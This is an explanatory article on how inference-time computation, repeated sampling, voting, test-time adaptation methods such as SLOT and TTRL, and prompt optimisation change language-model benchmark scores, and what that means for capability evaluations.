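# How test-time adaptation and extra inference-time computation change language model benchmark scores, and what this means for capability evaluations

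## What does a benchmark score measure besides the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure the abilities of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and government institutes rely on them when judging whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

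The same model can score quite differently on a benchmark depending on how long it may work on each question, how many tries it gets and which of its answers counts. Much of this difference comes from test-time compute (also called inference-time compute), the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. A related practice, test-time adaptation, changes a model's weights, internal features or prompt for one input or one test set, and usually discards the change afterwards.

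### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it answers. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a limit. Each token requires another pass through the weights, so longer answers take more computation. They can also be better, because each new token depends on everything before it. Reasoning models therefore write out intermediate steps before the final answer, sometimes using many thousands of tokens.

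The choice of token usually involves a random draw, known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the raw score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If one token is three times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is nine times as likely at temperature 0.5 and only about 1.7 times as likely at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, and different seeds can give different answers to the same question. One different word early in a solution may change everything after it.

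Two runs at temperature 0 should be identical, but often they aren't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with traffic, which changes the order of the additions. Traffic can therefore slightly change a model's token probabilities, which is enough to change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

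### What a benchmark consists of

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of which are kept for testing. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve problems that take two to eight steps, and the metric is whether the final answer is correct. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social-science term "construct" for such a phenomenon, and treats a benchmark score as an indicator with its own measurement error.

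Exact matching works when the answer is a number or a letter. When a correct answer can take several forms, evaluators often have a second language model judge it, and for code they run tests. Each method can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, a model may solve a problem but get no credit because the marking program could not read the format of its answer. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators don't mistake formatting errors for a lack of ability.

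Several other benchmarks recur in research on test-time compute. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong US high-school students. It has two versions a year, each with fifteen questions whose answers are all whole numbers. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so random guessing would score 25% on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a question was included only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong.

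Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer, and used a language model to grade answers. They describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). FrontierMath contains original mathematics problems from undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the full set has 338 problems, all but twelve of them private, and models must give each answer as a short Python function. The version matters because in May 2026 Epoch AI's review of the earlier set flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*).

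SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench test models as agents that issue commands, read the results and continue. SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 programming tasks from 41 software projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The model must change the code to make certain failing tests pass without breaking others. Each Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, an isolated computing environment, a reference solution and a test suite that checks whether the agent succeeded (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in fields from system administration to scientific computing.

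### Model, protocol and chance

The protocol is everything about how an evaluator runs and scores a model: the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the number of attempts, any feedback and the grading. It includes the token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one task before the software stops it. Let p_i(M, P) be the probability that model M, under protocol P, gets question i right. Then the score from one run through a benchmark of N questions is

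score = (1/N) Σ_i p_i(M, P) + chance

where the last term is the luck of that particular run. A new model changes M. An evaluator can change P in an afternoon, and the chance term changes by itself every time.

SWE-Bench Pro shows how much P can include. Deng and colleagues ran every model with the same scaffold, SWE-Agent, using one default prompt and at most 50 turns. (A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns.) They also tried another scaffold, Agentless, but concentrated on SWE-Agent because Agentless had trouble editing several files at once and produced low scores. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a newer model, used a third scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent, and altered the test environment so that agents could not find the true solution in the project's history. The alteration seems sensible, but it means that the two papers' SWE-Bench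 Pro scores come from somewhat different tests.

When two scores for the same model differ, readers often can't tell which part of the evaluation setup caused the difference. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI suspects that evaluation settings explain the gap, but evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

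A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, both averaged over questions. If the attempts are independent and each is correct with probability p_i on question i, that question contributes 1 − (1 − p_i)^k to the average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three sample programming problems that its model solves in one attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark made of these three problems, the same weights would score 36% at pass@1, 63% at pass@10 and 80% at pass@100.

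Evaluators have to estimate these probabilities. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k is tempting, but for k above 1 it gives a figure that is too low on average.

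Pass@k also assumes that the best of the k samples can always be identified. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests selects the best sample. A programmer with a complete test suite can come close to this, but someone who asks a model for legal advice and gets a hundred answers has no way to tell which is right.

### One leaderboard's settings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes its settings in unusual detail. As of November 2026, its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives these settings for five of them.

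| Evaluation | Tasks | Attempts per task | Limits on an attempt | How an attempt scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 500 steps | Every test must pass |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 1,000 steps | Every test must pass |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 657 | 1 | 50 turns | Share of objectives met, or zero after a forbidden action |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5 | One reply, no tools | Every criterion must pass |
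| HLE-Diamond (revised Humanity's Last Exam) | 1,000 | 1 | No tools | A judge model accepts the answer |

A different choice in almost any cell could change the scores. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the documents' text on its own and uses a different judge model from the benchmark's creator, Surge AI. It warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Settings also differ between versions of a test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 used another scaffold and a cap of 250 steps, while an older subset, Terminal-Bench Hard, had caps of 100 steps and a million input tokens. Artificial Analysis found that these older caps mostly cut off models stuck in unproductive loops and had no consistent effect on performance. That may not hold for newer models or harder tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute's budget studies examine this possibility.

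The company also varies its headline metric. For most tests it reports pass@1. For AA-AnalystAgent, a test of spreadsheet analysis, it reports pass^5, the share of questions that a model gets right on all five attempts, because it considers an analyst whose work has to be rechecked to be of little use. On Chen and colleagues' three problems, five attempts each would give an expected pass^5 of 20%, a pass@1 of 36% and a pass@5 of 54%.

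### Four ways to raise a score without a new model

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. An elicitation gain is a rise in score from changing the protocol while keeping the released model the same. There are broadly four ways to get one.

An evaluator can let the model work longer within a single attempt by raising its token budget. On a mathematics question, the model can then use more reasoning tokens before it answers. An agent can run more commands and spend more time reading error messages, and it has more chances to fix its mistakes.

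An evaluator can also allow more attempts and use a rule to choose among them. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, selects the most common answer. It needs no outside help, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. A verifier, which may be a test, a program or another model, assesses whether each candidate is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained one for GSM8K and used it to rank 100 candidate solutions per problem. Some evaluators also tell the model, during the test, whether its submission was correct. This oracle feedback gives the model information it may not have in ordinary use.

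Temporary adaptation changes the model itself. The SLOT method, for instance, fits a small set of extra parameters to each prompt before the model answers. It makes more sense to count the adaptation procedure as part of the protocol than to call the adapted model a new model, because the developer has released nothing new and the change usually disappears after the question or test set.

The remaining way to raise a score is a better prompt or scaffold. A prompt can ask for step-by-step work or spell out the answer format, and a scaffold can supply a calculator, a file editor or notes from earlier turns. These categories overlap in practice, since a scaffold that makes an agent run its tests and start again after a failure also makes it work longer and, in effect, gives it more attempts.

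### Two opposite errors

One error is to credit a method or a model with a gain that came from the protocol or from luck. If a team adds a new technique and the score rises by two points, but the new runs also had a higher token limit, the higher limit may explain the whole gain. Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way if the newer model ran with a better scaffold, or if its developer published the best of several runs.

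The opposite error is to mistake a low score for inability. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a correct solution gets zero on most tests, the same as an agent that couldn't start the task. A model also gets zero if its scaffold can't edit the files the task requires. For safety evaluations this is probably the more dangerous mistake, because the evaluator wants to know what a determined person could get the model to do, and that person can pay for more tokens or write a better scaffold.

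The two errors can make each other worse. If a researcher runs the baseline badly, its score understates what the model could already do, and any new method measured against it looks better than it is. The remedies can also conflict. Giving every system the same compute budget makes a comparison fairer, but a small budget may make all the scores too low. One way to avoid this is to measure a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the test-time compute it was allowed, though this takes far more compute than a single run.

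## How does adapting a model to each prompt raise its score?

Training a model normally requires questions with known answers. A method that adapts the model during a benchmark run can't use the benchmark's answers, so it must use other data. SLOT (May 2025) adapts the model using the text of the question itself. Other methods use worked examples that come with the task, the model's own most common answer, or a separate set of questions with known answers.

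### SLOT step by step

*SLOT* (Sample-specific Language Model Optimization at Test-time, 2025) treats each prompt as a small piece of training text. Because a language model can predict the next token at every position in a text, software can measure how well the model predicts the prompt, then adjust the model slightly to improve those predictions. The adjustment is meant to make the model follow the prompt's instructions more closely.

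The adjustment happens at the very end of the model. For a prompt of n tokens, x_1 to x_n, the model's layers produce a list of d numbers at each position, the final hidden features. (In models of this size, d is typically a few thousand.) Together these lists form an n × d table, H. A matrix W, the output head, converts each list into raw scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary. SLOT adds a single vector δ, also d numbers long, to every row of H, so the raw scores become

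W(H + δ)

For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model reads the prompt once, and the software stores H.
2. The vector δ starts at zero, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.
3. The software computes the cross-entropy of the prompt, L(δ) = − Σ log p(x_{i+1} | x_1, …, x_i; δ), with i running from 1 to n − 1. L is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next.
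4. An optimiser called AdamW changes δ slightly to reduce L. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually for three rounds in all.
5. The model writes its answer, with the final δ added to the features of every new token.
6. The software discards δ and starts from zero on the next question.

AdamW moves each entry in δ by roughly the learning rate, 0.01, in each round, so after three rounds no entry is far outside the range −0.03 to 0.03. The model's own weights don't change.

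Placing δ after the last layer keeps the added computation small. H doesn't depend on δ, so each optimisation step needs only the output head, not another pass through the layers. On 30 GSM8K questions with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, five steps raised the running time from 161.5 to 174.3 seconds, or 7.9%. The timings are noisy, since running just one step was faster (158.7 seconds) than no adaptation. The slowdown was larger in a separate test, where a small reasoning model generated 12 to 24% fewer tokens per second with SLOT than without it at the default learning rate.

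In the headline result, SLOT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 57.54% to 66.19%. The prompt asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another, and the unadapted model often didn't do this. As the number of SLOT steps increased from zero to five, the shares of correctly formatted responses and correct answers both rose.

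### What the vector does to an answer

Because W is a matrix, W(H + δ) equals WH + Wδ. The second term holds one number for each token in the vocabulary, and it is the same at every position. SLOT's entire effect on an answer is therefore a fixed bonus or penalty for each token, from the first word to the last. If tokens i and j have bonuses b_i and b_j, then at temperature 1 the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of

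exp(b_i − b_j)

A penalty of 1 relative to another token removes nearly two-thirds of a token's odds against it.

*SLOT* lists the tokens that gain and lose most on GSM8K after five steps. Words such as "reasoning", "think" and "thinking" gain the most. Digits, "should" and "will" lose, and the end-of-text token loses the most.

The loss function partly explains this list. At each position, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is Wᵀ(y − p), where p holds the model's predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Summed over the prompt, this tends to raise tokens that occur more often than the model expected and lower those that occur less often. The end-of-text token doesn't occur in the middle of a prompt, so any probability the model gave it pushes it down. "Think" presumably appears in the template that asks for tagged reasoning. If so, part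 of the shift will be much the same for every question, because they all use that template.

A lower chance of stopping makes answers longer on average, and *SLOT* suggests that the extra length may help with hard problems. In one of its examples, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the model has to find the price of a cup. The unadapted model writes that it will calculate the cost of the plates, but never does so and answers $100. With SLOT, the model writes out the arithmetic (36,000 − 1,200 = 34,800, divided by 240 cups) and gets the correct answer, $145.

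So part of the 8.65-point gain may come from longer answers, and part from answers in a format that the marking program can read. To help separate these effects from real adaptation to the question, researchers could apply one fixed penalty to the end-of-text token on every question as a control and see how much of the gain remains. *SLOT* has no such control and doesn't report answer lengths. Its baseline is also well below the GSM8K score that Qwen's developers published for the same model. On the older Qwen-7B, where the evaluation followed Qwen's own setup, SLOT added 3.0 points on GSM8K (51.2% to 54.2%). On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, it added 8.55 points on the hard subset but only 1.05 on average, and the humanities score fell.

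### Later evidence on per-question methods

Other groups have done little to replicate SLOT. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model that specialises in mathematics. With SLOT, the model solved two more of the 30 AIME problems, the same gain as in the original paper, but its score on AMC, an easier contest, did not change. Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) also list SLOT's gains for two models in *Model Whisper*. These gains match the original ones to the second decimal place even where the baselines differ, so the team probably took them from the original paper instead of running SLOT again.

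Newer methods adjust the model at an earlier stage. LTPO, the method in *Thinking on the Fly* (2025), adds placeholder tokens to the prompt and optimises their internal representations for each question. *Thinking on the Fly* also tests the same placeholders without optimisation, a kind of control that SLOT lacks. They did worse in nearly all cases, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

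*Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) replaced per-question optimisation with a single vector, the average difference between the model's hidden features in successful and unsuccessful answers, and used it to steer the model on every question. Computing the vector requires knowing which of the earlier answers were correct. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the fixed vector beat LatentSeek, which runs a compute-heavy optimisation for each question. Much of the gain from per-question methods may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers, rather than from adapting to the particular question.

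### Training on a task's own examples

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) used a much richer signal, from the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the example pairs include their outputs, a model can train on them first without seeing anything outside the puzzle.

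With three pairs, for instance, software can hide the output of one, have the model predict it from the other two, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this for each pair. Rotating or recolouring all the grids in the same way produces more practice puzzles. The software restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

This test-time training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of fine-tuned baselines. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on ARC's public validation set, and 61.9% when combined with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that reproduces the examples.

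On ARC, a model that correctly predicts a hidden grid has probably picked up at least part of the rule, whereas a model can get better at predicting a SLOT prompt without getting better at solving the problem in it. That may be why the gains on ARC are so much larger. But ARC suits the method unusually well, because most benchmark questions don't come with worked examples.

### Rewarding the most common answer

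In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually depends on an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the key with a majority vote. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, has the model write 64 answers to a question and treats the most common final answer as correct. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. The software then updates the model's weights using 32 of the 64 answers.

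This continues for 10 rounds on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024, with new votes in each round. The model is then scored on the same questions. Zuo and colleagues obtained the following pass@1 scores, in per cent, before and after these rounds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
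| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking mode off) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics and small on GPQA Diamond, where the smallest model stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. They also depend on the model. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, even though it had already gone through expensive training in reasoning, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

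Zuo and colleagues found that the trained model can score higher than the original model's majority vote, even though it learns only from its own votes. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better labels for the next round of training.

A wrong label also does less damage than it seems. Suppose 20 of the 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 12 are correct, and the remaining 32 are scattered over other wrong numbers. The vote picks a wrong answer, but the 32 scattered answers still correctly get zero reward, so half of the rewards are right. Wrong labels do the least damage when there are many possible wrong answers, as on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. On a four-option test, wrong answers concentrate on the same few letters, which may be one reason for the weak GPQA results.

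### When the majority is wrong

A confident majority may still be wrong, and the votes alone don't reveal it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and let m be the number of votes, which is odd to rule out ties. If ρ is at least 1/2 + γ, the probability that the vote produces a wrong label is at most

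exp(−2mγ²)

If ρ is at most 1/2 − γ, the probability of a wrong label is at least 1 − exp(−2mγ²).

If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, γ is 0.2, and the chance of a wrong label is at most about 30% with 15 votes and at most 0.6% with 65. If the model is right only 30% of the time, that chance is at least about 70% with 15 votes and at least 99.4% with 65. So on questions that the model usually gets wrong, more votes make a wrong label more likely, and training then pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

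A rising average can hide this. If a model answers ten two-choice questions, getting six right 60% of the time and four right 40% of the time, its expected pass@1 is 52%. Training it to always give its majority answer raises pass@1 to 60%, but the model then always fails the four questions it used to get right 40% of the time. Given many attempts per question, the original model would have got nearly all ten right at least once. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at all might learn less from the adapted model than from the original. TTRL must do more than this kind of sharpening, because it exceeds the original model's majority vote, but the averages don't show how much more.

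Wang and colleagues propose a method that updates the model more cautiously when the votes are split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It doesn't help when a clear majority of the votes go to a wrong answer, an error that in general nobody can detect without outside information.

Several other groups have tried to make the votes more reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that voting often leads to confirmation bias, and also takes into account the model's confidence in each reasoning step. It reports relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *TTVS* (2026), another successor to TTRL, keeps the simple majority reward. As of late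 2026, research continues, but there is still no general remedy for a model that is consistently wrong.

### Rewriting the prompt

SLOT, TTRL and test-time training on ARC all need access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence on them comes from fairly small open models. Prompt optimisation only requires sending text and reading the replies. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* that it therefore also works with closed models such as GPT-6. It is often the only one of these methods available to outside evaluators of such models.

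Prompt optimisation usually alternates between two models. A task model answers practice questions using the current instructions, and an optimiser model then uses the mistakes to write better instructions. GEPA, one of the best-known systems, combines this written feedback with an evolutionary search over many candidate prompts. Its selection is Pareto-based, which roughly means that it can keep a prompt that is the best on some examples even if another has a higher average score. This preserves instructions that fix unusual kinds of mistakes.

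The practice questions generally come with answers, so researchers have to keep them separate from the test questions. The final prompt then stays the same for the whole test. Any gain comes partly from these labelled examples, which SLOT and TTRL don't use.

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested TextGrad, a prompt optimiser, on GPT-4.1, which had to choose the better of two responses to a question about an image. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.0% on VLRewardBench, but only from 80.8% to 82.1% on Multimodal RewardBench. The optimised prompt also made the model more sensitive to the order of the two responses. On VLRewardBench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses swapped places fell from 80.1% to 74.9%.

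A search for better settings may also find no improvement. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes 23 experiments that each changed one setting, such as the prompt or temperature, when running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a 50-problem mathematics test. The unchanged setup averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. The best variant, which had the model start with code, scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 on two more runs, for an average of 37.7.

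More searching doesn't reliably help either. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for sorting group chat messages into separate conversations. It measured test-set performance after every 20,000 model calls, up to 100,000, and found no steady improvement. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) introduces a newer optimiser that groups mistakes into categories, and reports results at least as good as GEPA's while using fewer tokens on the search. It tested the resulting prompts several times but ran each optimiser only once per dataset, so its results can't show whether a second search would have found an equally good prompt.

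### One question or a whole test set

SLOT starts over with each question, and test-time training on ARC starts over with each puzzle. *SLM-TTA* (2025), a method for models that process speech, adapts to small batches and restores the original weights after each one. TTRL instead keeps its changes from one question to the next, and the model has trained on every test question by the time it is scored.

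Under an ordinary protocol P, model M gets question i right with probability p_i(M, P), and the other questions on the test make no difference. After adaptation to the whole test set, the probability becomes

p_i(M, P; x_1, …, x_N)

where x_1 to x_N are all the questions. Removing some of them, or adding others, could change the result on question i.

The model doesn't see the answer key, but it can learn a lot about the test's topics, format and difficulty from the questions alone. It also gets to practise on them. In TTRL's AIME experiment, 80 rounds of 64 answers come to 5,120 attempts at each problem, assuming that a round covers every problem once. The 16 attempts that determine pass@1 come afterwards. The result is formally a pass@1 score, but a user who asks the original model a single new question can't expect the same success rate.

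Kang and colleagues provide a rough comparison between tuning on a whole test and adapting to each question. Their method puts 20 artificial token vectors in front of the prompt and tunes them to make the model less uncertain about each token it writes. Tuning one set of vectors on all of MATH-500 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 39.4% to 68.4%. They report no gain on the same model and benchmark for SLOT, which adapts to each question separately. The two methods also differ in where they intervene in the model and what they learn from, among other things, so tuning on the whole test may explain only part of the gap. The benefit of the vectors also depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 50.6% to 49.4%.

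Memorising its own answers to the test questions can't fully explain why an adapted model scores higher. Kang and colleagues found that vectors tuned on MATH-500 also helped on AMC problems, and Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL on one benchmark improved scores on others. The adapted models seem to have picked up a generally better way of answering, perhaps one they were already capable of. If the gains carry over this well, researchers could adapt the model on a separate set of questions and leave the test set untouched, which would make the score much easier to interpret.

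Whole-test adaptation has legitimate uses. For example, a company with thousands of similar documents to process could reasonably adapt a model to the entire collection first. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, studies a method that would suit this case. Like SLOT, the method trains the model to predict its input better, but it trains across unlabelled test data and concentrates on the texts the model predicts worst. The paper reports improvements of at least 20% on specialised knowledge. Such a score measures how well the procedure works on a large batch of similar inputs.

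When a model adapts as it goes, its score also depends on the order of the questions. Jwa and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 revise its own judging instructions after every four cases, without any labels, and averaged the results over three random orders. Accuracy on VLRewardBench rose from 62.9% to 74.5%, slightly more than TextGrad achieved with labelled examples, but accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell from 80.8% to 79.9%. The method used about 11 times as much text as ordinary judging. A bad early revision can make many later verdicts wrong, so an error margin that treats the cases as independent will probably be too narrow.

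OpenAI had to set rules for this in Parameter Golf, a public contest in spring 2026 to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. In this kind of test the text is both the question and the answer, which makes it easy to adapt to the answer by accident. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* highlights an entry that avoided this by scoring each chunk of text before training on it. The entry also reset the model at the end of each document. OpenAI accepted it but said that such methods "pushed the boundary between model improvement and evaluation strategy".

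Other competitors fitted SLOT's vector to the same tokens they were about to score, whereas the original SLOT fits it only to the prompt. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio reports a score of 0.7406 bits per byte with this method. When Maio fitted the vector only to earlier text, the score was 1.1775, compared with 1.1602 without SLOT. Maio calls the difference an improvement, but on these figures it is a small loss. Either way, almost all of the apparent gain came from access to the text the model was supposed to predict. Another competitor, resouer (2026), withdrew a SLOT entry with a score of 0.9300 after a test showed that its predictions depended on the target tokens. The replacement used only earlier text and scored 1.0046.

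Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the whole contest, excluding 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that the validation text had leaked into them. Among the remaining 1,430, the 242 entries with SLOT-type adaptation scored 0.139 bits per byte better on average than those without it. Much of this difference reflects timing, because later entries also included many other improvements. Among only the 429 strongest entries, the advantage of the two most common kinds of test-time training became slightly negative. Entries differed in many ways at once, so this doesn't prove that adaptation made good models worse, but it suggests that comparisons with weaker models had made adaptation look more useful than it was.

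## How much do extra samples, votes and longer reasoning add?

An evaluator can use more computation without changing the model or the prompt, either by sampling many attempts at each question or by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. The benefit depends on the mix of easy and hard questions and, for repeated attempts, on who or what picks the final answer.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

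If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When success is rare, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds grows almost in proportion to k at first. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one success. The growth slows once most groups of k attempts already contain a success.

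The estimator from Chen and colleagues, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) for n attempts with c correct, is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. Any k of the n attempts are a fair sample of k attempts, so each group contains a success with probability pass@k, and the fraction has the right expected value. With ten attempts and one success, for example, half of the possible groups of five contain the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the formula above would give only 41%. That shortcut is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is convex, so underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

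A benchmark mixes questions of different difficulty. Imagine one with 100 questions, on which a model has the following expected results.

| Questions | Success rate per attempt | Correct with one attempt | Correct with a vote over very many attempts | At least one correct in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 0.3, and the right answer is the commonest | 9 | 30 | 29.2 |
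| 30 | 0.1, and one wrong answer is commoner | 3 | 0 | 19.5 |
| All 100 | 0.48 on average | 48 | 70 | 88.7 |

A company could truthfully publish the same model's score as 48% at pass@1, 70% with many votes or about 89% at pass@10.

The gain from extra samples depends on how success rates vary across questions, as well as on their average. If every question had a success rate of 0.48, pass@10 would be 99.9% instead of 89%. Real benchmarks show the same effect, often more strongly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, on 128 competition-style math problems from MATH. The model's average success rate on a single attempt is 27%, which would give a pass@10 of 96% if all the problems were equally hard. The actual pass@10 is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

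Repeated sampling also raises the score from random guessing. On a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, random guessing scores 25% at pass@1 and 94% at pass@10. A high pass@k therefore means much less on a multiple-choice test than on one where the answer is a program or a long number.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on repeated sampling, reported in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five benchmarks: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real problems reported in software projects. On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models. On SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is a whole session of reading and editing code, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts per problem.

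Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best published system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. On programming contest problems, the coverage of a very small model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. Repeated sampling could not help where a model had no real chance of producing a correct answer. No model in the Pythia family solved any of the same contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

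Coverage often followed a smooth curve, which Brown and colleagues fitted with

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Such a curve lets a researcher predict roughly what a larger number of attempts would achieve, although the fit was poor for some models on the formal proofs.

Several cheap attempts could also beat one expensive attempt. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. One attempt per problem solved 24.0% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. But the five-attempt score counts a problem as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with a new bug report usually has no such tests yet.

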